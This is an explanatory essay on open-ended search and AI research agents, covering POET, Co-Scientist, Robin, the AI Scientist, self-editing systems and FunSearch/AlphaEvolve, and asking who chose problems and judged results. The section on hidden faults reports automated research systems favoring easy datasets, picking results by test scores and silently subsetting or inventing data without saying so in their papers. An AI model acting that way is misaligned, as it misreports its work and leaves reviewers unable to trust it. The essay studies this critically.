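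Novelty search also needed human guidance. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they ended up, which makes sense for a maze. When they instead described each robot only by its closeness to the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A program also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed objective can guide a search poorly, though people may still need one to recognize success. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

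### A program that invents its own obstacle courses

The maze stayed the same throughout the search, but *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) changes the problems as well as the solutions. POET starts with an untrained two-legged walker on flat ground. It makes new courses by randomly altering the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness of existing ones. It keeps a new course only if a walker's first score on it is between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to those least like earlier courses. It trains each walker on its own course and occasionally tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

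In one run of POET, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then made a similar course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept tripping, but after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried this walker back on flat ground, what it had learned on the stumps helped it beat the crouching walker and take its place. With further training its score there reached 349, while the crouching walker, given the same amount of training, got no higher than 309.

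Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved. They used the same training method as POET and made five attempts per course. A walker needed 230 points to solve a course.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
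| Rough ground | 39.6 |

Most of the failed walkers had learned to go forward and then stop in front of an obstacle. The score deducted 100 points for a fall and nothing for standing still, so it was deceptive in the same way as the dead end in the maze.

Wang and colleagues also tried training walkers as a human teacher might, starting on flat ground and gradually making it more like the target course, with the same total amount of training as POET. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of difficult courses but failed on the other two. They also ran POET without letting walkers move between courses, and it solved none of the hardest class. Walkers evidently learned useful skills on courses that were not on the direct route to the target.

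These comparisons favor POET because Wang and colleagues picked the test courses from those it had already solved. They concede that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand, and most high-stakes work has such a target. A doctor who wants a treatment for Alzheimer's disease gains little from a program that reliably solves difficult problems but not necessarily that one. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a later paper by the same group, acknowledges that the original program still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization. The results also come from a simple two-dimensional world with a handful of obstacle types, so they show that deceptive objectives exist and that variety can overcome them, but not how common such objectives are in medicine or engineering.

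### From superintelligence to high-stakes applications

Hughes and colleagues cite POET as an example of stepping stones at work, but their own argument is more general. It can be put as four premises:

1. An artificial superintelligence would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person can.
2. One of these tasks is creating new knowledge, which people and societies keep doing without reaching an end.
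3. Creating knowledge in this way takes open-ended search, in which a system forms explanations, tests them against evidence and builds on what it learns.
4. Open-ended search within one set of fixed rules, such as a program playing Go against itself, cannot combine insights from separate fields.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence must be open-ended across many fields. The first two premises are nearly true by definition, because a system that could not make discoveries would be worse than people at something important. For the third, they point to the scientific method, which has worked this way since the Enlightenment. The fourth is also plausible. The rules of Go keep the search small enough to manage, and people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. Wang and colleagues similarly write that no amount of competition at a fixed task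 will produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics.

But this conclusion is about superintelligence, which finding a new antibiotic, for example, may not require. The argument applies to high-stakes applications only if some of them depend on knowledge that people with narrow tools cannot create, or cannot create soon enough. Aircraft collision avoidance does not depend on such knowledge, because engineers already know what they want to prevent, but it is much more plausible that treating a disease with no known mechanism does. Hughes and colleagues say little to support this premise. They claim that open-ended discovery is essential for managing the risks of superintelligence, in the way that societies develop new institutions to govern capable people, but this gives no reason to build a superintelligence.

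*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) comes closer to defending the missing premise. It describes an ordinary AI task as one in which people supply the problem, a representation of it, a goal, some tools and an evaluator. The representation includes the variables the system can use, and no amount of searching will find a variable that people left out. If the chemist's catalyst is failing because of an impurity in the gas supply, a program that has only temperature and pressure readings can test millions of formulas and never find the cause. Someone has to notice that every formula fails in the same weeks and suggest measuring the gas.

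This is a real limit on fixed objectives, but it doesn't settle who should do the noticing. The chemist could do it, or a colleague who once had the same trouble. Yang and colleagues want AI systems to do it and are promoting one of their own. But they would measure the discoveries of the whole system, and they count any people who take part as members of it.

### Whether AI tools narrow science

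If narrow tools drew scientists toward problems that already have plenty of data and a clear score, science as a whole might find fewer stepping stones. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such an effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, which flagged 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as having used AI. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

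Individual scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who do not, and receive almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who use AI take 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but early adopters may also be more ambitious or better funded in ways that a publication record does not show.

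To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely the points in each batch were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues also report that AI adoption reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%.

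Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but they make up less than 1% of all papers. If scientists had written them in addition to everything else, the total range of science could not have shrunk. It shrinks only if AI draws scientists away from less popular topics. That may well be happening, since scientists have limited time, but the difference in range does not prove it. Most of the AI papers also used older kinds of machine learning, and Hao and colleagues call their results for recent generative AI preliminary.

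The narrower range has two plausible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that AI tools need examples to learn from, as the poor predictions for RNA suggest. Hao and colleagues found that the topics where scientists adopt AI differ from others in the amount of available data, but hardly at all in funding priority or earlier impact. The other explanation is that scientists choose work that is rewarded. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, the research group of James Evans, a coauthor of the study, writes that local incentives push scientists to "optimize what's already known". Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, likewise thinks the obstacle is how people organize research, so adding more AI will not remove it.

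AlphaFold offers a way to separate the two explanations because it is an extremely narrow tool. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, many for proteins that few people had studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that basic research on proteins with no known structure before then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. A narrow tool had moved scientists toward neglected subjects, probably because it supplied data where there had been none, whereas most AI methods work only where data already exist. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar shift in early drug development, where companies may have stronger reasons to stay with familiar targets.

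A narrow tool therefore does not have to narrow science, and much of the outcome seems to depend on incentives. Hao and colleagues also do not compare narrow tools with open-ended ones. A research agent that learned from published papers which topics are promising might concentrate on the same popular fields.

### Where the search for novelty fails

The third maze shows the risk of relying on novelty alone. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so robots could wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, so the result is not a reason to return to that score. Novelty search had worked in the enclosed mazes because the walls left few ways to be different without learning to navigate.

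Science mostly lacks such walls. There are about 10^130 possible proteins with 100 amino acids (20^100), and nearly all of them are new and useless. Hughes and colleagues concede that an open-ended system searching all proteins or all of mathematics could spend its time on useless proteins and obscure theorems, and that nobody yet knows how to steer such a system toward a goal without making it less open-ended.

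They hope that foundation models can help, because a model trained on human writing has picked up some sense of what people find interesting. It could stand in for the human observer and direct the search toward results that people would value. This is reasonable, but it partly brings back the original problem, because if the model's standard for what is interesting stays fixed, it is a fixed objective and may be deceptive. A model trained on the biology of 1965 might have rated bacteria in hot springs as a curiosity. A model that keeps learning from new results could avoid this, provided that someone or something can tell it which results mattered.

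### Frontiers that people reached by planning

Some great achievements were planned. In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in 1969. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the whole human genome and announced in 2003 that it had finished. AlphaFold's developers also pursued a target that biologists had agreed on for decades.

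Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest goals, meaning goals one step away from what people can already do. On this view the Moon landing was a modest goal despite its cost, because engineers already had rockets and computers and knew the physics. The Manhattan Project also fits. It could aim at a bomb only because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms split. They made that discovery while trying to identify the elements that form when neutrons strike uranium.

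This reply is convincing about uranium, but its defenders can make it fit any outcome. They can say that a planned project succeeded because the stepping stones were in place, or failed because they were missing. The theory is useful only if we can tell in advance which goals are close enough to plan for, and nobody can do this reliably. In 1990, protein structure prediction could have looked as distant as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but researchers succeeded thirty years later by pursuing a fixed objective. Given this uncertainty, a planner has good reason to support both directed projects and free exploration, which is roughly what governments already do when they fund research.

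### Whether the machine has to be the open-ended part

The most serious objection to the argument is that science is already open-ended, so the machines scientists use may not need to be. Scientists keep producing results that other scientists find new and can learn from, and they change their questions as they go. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe open-ended invention as the way people and societies accumulate knowledge. The biochemists learned of Brock's bacteria through ordinary scientific papers, and no single person or instrument had to predict the connection.

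Picbreeder, the standard example of stepping stones, also works this way. The program only produces variations, and people make all the choices. A later user can take up a picture for reasons the earlier one never had, which is how an alien face became a car. That example is good evidence that discovery as a whole must be open to surprises, but it does little to show that software must do the choosing.

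Defenders of open-ended systems can answer that human attention then limits the pace. In each of its three main runs, POET considered replacing the walker on a course about 19,000 times. If a person had spent five minutes on each decision, the decisions alone would have taken almost 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. POET finished each run in about ten days. The difference would matter even more in a field where tools can test an idea overnight but scientists need a month to decide what to test next. Faster tools would save almost no time there, for the same reason that AlphaFold can do only so much for a drug program.

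The answer is good, but it supports the claim that discovery would otherwise be much slower, not impossible. Human attention is also less scarce than the example of one person suggests, because millions of scientists work at the same time, and better incentives could spread them across more topics.

An open-ended machine also needs human attention. POET could make its own decisions because a simulator scored every walker immediately. Without such an evaluator, people have to work out whether each strange result is important, wrong or dangerous, and this work grows with the number of results. If they fall behind, they can no longer guide the system, and it stops being open-ended for them. The gain in speed should therefore be largest in fields like mathematics and software, where a computer can check much of the work, and much smaller in medicine, where new ideas still have to go through trials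 in patients.

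## What research agents have achieved and how far they directed themselves

Research agents have now produced drug candidates, scientific papers and mathematical proofs, which provide some evidence of how much of the open-ended part of science a machine can take over. To interpret each result, we need to know who chose the problem, who proposed the hypothesis, who set the test and who judged the outcome. A company can truthfully announce that its AI discovered a drug even if people did three of these four things.

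Adam, a robotic laboratory whose makers reported its discoveries in 2009, is one of the oldest research agents and one of the most independent. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes how Adam generated hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do in metabolism and tested them with its own equipment. People later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Adam's successor, Eve, used statistics to decide which compounds were worth testing and found an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

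Adam was a narrow system that could work only on yeast biology, but within that field it directed itself more than most later agents have. A modern agent's success may therefore be evidence for breadth but not for self-direction, or the reverse.

### Drug candidates from Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist types in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes the system as a team of agents that all run Google's Gemini 2.0 language model with different instructions. One agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts. Another reviews each hypothesis by breaking it into assumptions and checking them separately. Others combine or simplify the best hypotheses and group similar ones. After each round, one agent summarizes the recurring criticisms,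 and the system adds this summary to the instructions for the next round without changing the language model.

A tournament decides which hypotheses survive. Each newcomer gets a rating of 1,200, and the system then compares hypotheses in pairs, using the Elo method that ranks chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the chance that A wins is

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

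A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat a newcomer about 76% of the time. Winning raises a hypothesis's rating, and beating a stronger opponent raises it more.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computing time. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as self-improvement, but the same language model wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches between them, so the rise shows mainly that the model rated its later work higher. In a much smaller check with human experts, biomedical researchers ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. The experts also gave it the highest scores for novelty and impact, at 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small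 for reliable conclusions.

Laboratory experiments are a better test. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat cancers they are not yet used for. For acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists read the 30 highest-ranked suggestions and picked five drugs to try on cells in a dish. Three of the five inhibited the cells. That rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to drugs chosen by oncologists alone or drawn at random from the same list. The most potent of the three, binimetinib, had done little for patients with relapsed leukemia in an earlier trial. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated.

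In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukemia, without human feedback. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, clearly inhibited leukemia cells. The table shows the concentration that halved each cell line's growth, so a lower number means a more sensitive line.

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
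|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (noncancerous control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control. The last two rows are much less encouraging, because KIRA6 would harm the noncancerous cells at a lower dose than it would take to stop those leukemia cells. The result is useful because KIRA6 may be worth studying for one subtype of the disease, but it is far from a treatment.

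Two other projects relied more on connecting distant fields. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a Stanford geneticist, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs to treat liver scarring. Co-Scientist suggested proteins that control which genes are active as drug targets, and experts chose its three top-ranked hypotheses to test. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold to treat a type of cancer.

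The other project concerned stretches of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance among bacteria. Biologists had discovered how one family of them gets into so many different species, but had not published the answer. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that this DNA uses the tails of many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This matched the biologists' finding. As in CASP, the answer existed but was not public, although CASP uses dozens of proteins and this test had only one question. The biologists had also done the hard part of recognizing that the question was worth asking, and their experiments established the answer.

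In all these projects, Co-Scientist proposed a list of ideas and a scientist decided which to try, so it is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an independent agent. Google has begun to change this. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated chemical reactor and had it design a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the intended one.

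### Robin's choice of the next experiment

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, takes over one more step by interpreting an experiment's results and proposing the next experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026). The researchers chose the disease and did all the physical work, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

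Robin first searched the literature for a mechanism to target. It suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to swallow and clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then proposed drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells. According to *put the lab in the loop*, a summary of the work, a research compound called Y-27632 nearly doubled phagocytosis in the first round. The team gave Robin the data, and it proposed ripasudil, a drug doctors already use that belongs to the same class as Y-27632. Ripasudil was the most potent compound they tested.

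Robin next proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with ripasudil. The results pointed to ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells, as a possible new drug target. The researchers had asked only for a treatment, so Robin's choice of experiment is a small example of the catalyst agent's freedom to change the question. Robin also proposed a second drug, KL001, which works through the cells' daily clock. FutureHouse (2025) knew of no earlier proposal to use that mechanism against the disease.

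Ghareeb and colleagues credit Robin with every hypothesis, data analysis and figure in the main text. Human analysts who worked from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. But the 2025 preprint, *Robin*, says that the part of the system that analyzes data relied heavily on instructions written by experts, and that other researchers had already suggested drugs of ripasudil's class for the wet form of the disease. Robin proposed them for the dry form, for a different reason. Apparently nobody had done so before, though someone who knew both literatures could have.

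All this evidence comes from cells, so nobody yet knows whether ripasudil would help a patient. A person decides when a drug candidate is good enough for Robin to stop. Nature Asia reports that the developers of both Robin and Co-Scientist intend to always keep a scientist involved.

### A machine-written paper at a workshop

Machine learning research is easier to automate than biology research because most of its experiments run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes a broad theme and produces a finished paper. It lists ideas, searches the literature, and drops any idea that too closely resembles published work.

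It then explores a tree of experiments. Each node is one version of the code, with its results. The system runs the code, marks the node as faulty if the program crashes or the graphs make no sense, and decides which nodes to repair or develop further. It goes through four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning it, carrying out the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. Finally, the system writes the paper, and a separate program reviews it.

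Lu and colleagues submitted three such papers to a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, almost certainly high enough for acceptance. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

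The AI Scientist's one workshop acceptance from three papers is a real achievement, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so two of three average papers would typically get in. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. They list naive ideas, faulty code and invented citations among the system's common failures.

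The automated reviewer has a less obvious weakness. Lu and colleagues compare its decisions with those of human reviewers using balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of good papers accepted + share of bad papers rejected)

Here, a good paper is one that the conference accepted. The automated reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too new to be in its training data. Human reviewers got the same score in an earlier experiment, but their errors were different. The automated reviewer accepted 83% of the good papers and rejected 48% of the bad ones, while the human reviewers accepted 48% of the good papers and rejected 83% of the bad ones.

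The difference matters when most papers are bad. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are good. At those rates, the automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so 15% of the accepted papers would be good. The human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% would be good. Most of the accepted papers would be bad in both cases, but the automated reviewer would leave people with more than twice as many to check.

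*Closing the Empirical Loop* reports that a group of agents developed three cognitive science studies with human participants, from the question to the finished manuscript. People launched and monitored the experiments and chose among versions of the figures. Experts had to review the manuscripts because no objective test of a paper's quality exists.

### Faults that the finished paper hides

Reviewers normally assume that researchers did what their paper says they did. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether this holds for two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a classification task based on sequences of colored shapes, so that neither system could have seen it in training, and set up situations in which a careless or dishonest researcher would do something wrong.

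In one experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing their methods. In over 80% of its choices, Agent Laboratory took datasets from the first four on the list. The AI Scientist chose evenly across levels of difficulty until Luo and colleagues showed it the best known scores, and then it favored the easier datasets.

Another experiment looked at how the systems choose which results to report. A machine-learning researcher should select a method using one set of data and then measure its performance on separate test data. Using the test results to select a method makes it look better than it is. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good on the test data, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

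Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results to choose from, then reversed the order of the candidates' test scores and left everything else the same. This should not have affected the choice, but Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the candidate that was best by the proper measure fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and the AI Scientist chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. The fault was in the design of both systems, which passed the test scores to the language model that made the choice.

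Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that the systems had trained on test data or deliberately chosen flattering measures. But both systems often used only part of a dataset, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. The researchers asked another AI to detect such faults, including some they had planted. When it saw only the paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the code and the complete logs, it was right 81.5% of the time. Peer review of the workshop paper therefore shows that the AI Scientist can write an acceptable paper, but is weaker evidence that the underlying research was sound.

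These systems ran on language models weaker than the newest ones, and Lu and colleagues found that the AI Scientist wrote steadily better papers when it used better models. A test from July 2026 suggests that the engineering has improved faster than the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, but they also know better than anyone what a good answer would look like.

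Full logs can also help settle who deserves credit for a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people chose the problem and supplied at least part of the hypothesis. A record of what the scientists typed and what the model answered might show how much Claude added, which a finished announcement cannot.

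### Mathematics and the mechanical check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the proof was found or how well it reads. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

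A reliable check makes even a system that usually fails useful. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A proof checker can pick out a correct one overnight. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read up to 300 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve take the same approach to computer programs, generating many candidates and testing them automatically.

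People still have to pose the problem and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, since a computer will also verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians had already asked most of the questions that the OpenAI results answer, as well as the 68 open problems that the research group Epoch AI gave to AI models in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These results are strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics. But because nobody asked the AI to choose the problems, they are much weaker evidence about whether it can decide which mathematics is worth doing.

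### Systems that revise their own goals or tests

People set the goal in all these cases, which Yang and colleagues consider typical of current systems, but a few systems direct more of their own work. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* reports that a system called SAGA can revise its goal when early results suggest the original is unproductive. Yang and colleagues report that laboratory results changed which proteins their drug-discovery system, GALILEO, rated as worth targeting and which tests it ran next. Over five rounds, GALILEO also derived a general rule for designing peptides (short chains of amino acids) from what it had learned. They caution that one system in one field does not establish their broader claims about AI that can make discoveries.

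In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly edits its own code to get better at tasks such as programming or writing papers, and also develops new versions of the evaluator that grades its work. Each evaluator stays fixed for a while so that the grades are comparable. A new version then replaces the current one only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as past decisions to accept or reject a paper.

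This rule limits how far the evaluator can drift. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true accuracy on those examples, and suppose that the system can estimate it to within *η*. The new evaluator must then satisfy

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*

If the estimates are accurate to within one percentage point, a replacement can be at most two points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The guarantee covers only the chosen examples, so an evaluator could still have faults that those examples do not reveal.

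The evolving evaluator seems to help. On programming tasks not used in the search, the resulting program solved 82.1%, up from 75.0% with a fixed evaluator. A panel of reviewers accepted 40.5% of its papers, up from 21.8%, but the reviewers were also AI systems, so the papers may have become more persuasive without becoming better science. Iacob and colleagues also trained evaluators to reject papers that earlier evaluators had wrongly accepted, which made them less lenient toward machine-written work. The system could change how it measured progress, but people still defined what counted as progress by supplying the tasks and the known answers.

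### Breadth and self-direction

The record gives moderate support to the view that discovery benefits from general systems. Co-Scientist and Robin were useful because they could connect findings from research on cancer drugs, liver disease and eye cells. Adam could form good hypotheses without such breadth, but only in a part of biology that scientists had already mapped well. However, none of these studies compared a general system with scientists who had the same time and money to spend on narrow tools. The biologists studying antibiotic resistance reached their answer before Co-Scientist did, so that discovery was possible without a general system. It is more plausible that discovery would be much slower without general systems, especially when it requires searching large literatures.

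These systems are also designed to be more general than they have been shown to be. The review *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* sensibly recommends judging each system by the tasks it has completed. The laboratory evidence for Co-Scientist comes mostly from a few problems in biomedicine.

The evidence for self-direction is weaker. In the cases with the firmest results, people chose the problem and usually the test as well. The AI Scientist had much more freedom, but its results were much less reliable. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the systems worked in different fields and few developers have tried letting an agent choose its own problem. Robin is the best evidence in favor, since it chose a follow-up experiment that led to a useful result. But Robin was only choosing the next step toward a goal that people had set, and a scientist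 could have approved that step in a few minutes.

Convincing evidence of more self-direction would be an agent that picked and solved a problem nobody had posed, and that experts later agreed was important. The workshop paper and the cognitive-science studies come closest, but people supplied the field in both, and experts have not yet recognized either in that way. The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main cases. Some entries are inferences from the published descriptions.

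| Case | Who chose the problem? | Who proposed the hypothesis? | Who set the test? | Who judged the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People chose yeast metabolism | Adam | Adam | Adam, then people |
| Co-Scientist on leukemia and liver disease | People | Co-Scientist; people picked from its list | People | People, from laboratory results |
| Co-Scientist on antibiotic resistance | People | Co-Scientist, after people had found the answer | People, in earlier experiments | People |
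| Robin | People chose the disease | Robin | Robin proposed it; people carried it out | Robin, then people |
| AI Scientist | People set the theme; the system chose the question | AI Scientist | AI Scientist | An automated reviewer, then human reviewers |
| Cognitive-science agents | People set the field; the agents chose the questions | The agents | The agents | Human experts |
| Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study | People | The agents | The agents | The original authors |
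| OpenAI's mathematics | People, for the most part | The model | The rules of proof | A proof checker for some; mathematicians for the rest |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | People | The system, by editing its own code | The system, within limits set by known answers | Automatic tests, known answers and AI reviewers |

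## Free search that ends in a fixed product

Research agents have produced their firmest results where people set the problem and a reliable test decided which answers to keep. This suggests a position between the two camps. A developer can let a search run freely where mistakes do little harm, test what it finds, and put only a frozen product into the high-stakes setting. A frozen product is the output of a search that no longer changes once people use it. The table of advice in ACAS X is a frozen product, but the calculation behind it had little freedom. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, search much more freely because a language model writes the candidates.

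### How FunSearch works

FunSearch looks for computer programs that score well on a test written by people. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid with three positions along each dimension. A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and no computer could check every set of them.

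The researchers supplied an evaluator that counts the points in a cap set. They also supplied a skeleton program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. FunSearch had to improve only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point the same one. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier functions from an archive, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
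2. A language model writes a new function that continues the series.
3. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and scores the result. It discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rules.
4. The surviving program enters the archive with its score.

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop but can be stricter about which programs enter the archive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption code, and only correct programs with top scores are archived. FunSearch's language model is not updated during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the archive.

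A search that always built on its best program could get stuck, like the robot in the dead end of the maze. FunSearch therefore divides its archive into separate "islands". Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs with identical results and chooses group *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

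Here *s*ᵢ is the group's score and *T* is a number called the temperature. If two groups score 5 and 4, FunSearch picks the better one 73% of the time when *T* is 1 and 99% of the time when *T* is 0.2. The temperature falls as the island fills up and then jumps back up, so weaker programs regularly have a chance of being picked and leading to better ones.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, so ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it.

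Because the results are programs, people can learn from reading them. In a related search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one program treated its 12 coordinates as four symmetric groups of three. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension to 2.2202. The record before FunSearch was 2.2180, and FunSearch alone had reached 2.2184, so most of the improvement came after people noticed the symmetry and changed the search. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

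### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centers

FunSearch could change only one short function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, optimize several scores at once and spend hours testing one candidate (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). To save time, it gives each candidate easy tests first and runs slower ones only if the early results are promising. It needs thousands of samples from its language models, while FunSearch needed millions.

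AlphaEvolve's most consequential early result was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of processor capacity cannot take another job even if it has plenty of memory left, so the memory is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives each machine the score

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, *m* is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Borg chooses the first machine, because the job would unbalance the second and might strand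 its memory.

Google tested the rule in a simulator of its data centers, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and finally in the data centers themselves. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been running for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule also has limited power, because it only ranks the machines that Borg has already determined can run a job. Novikov and colleagues preferred the rule to a neural network trained for the same task partly because engineers can read the rule, predict what it will do and fix it.

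The table gives this and other results. The last two come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and all the figures for practical applications are Google's own.

| Problem | Result | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications | 49, from a method published in 1969 |
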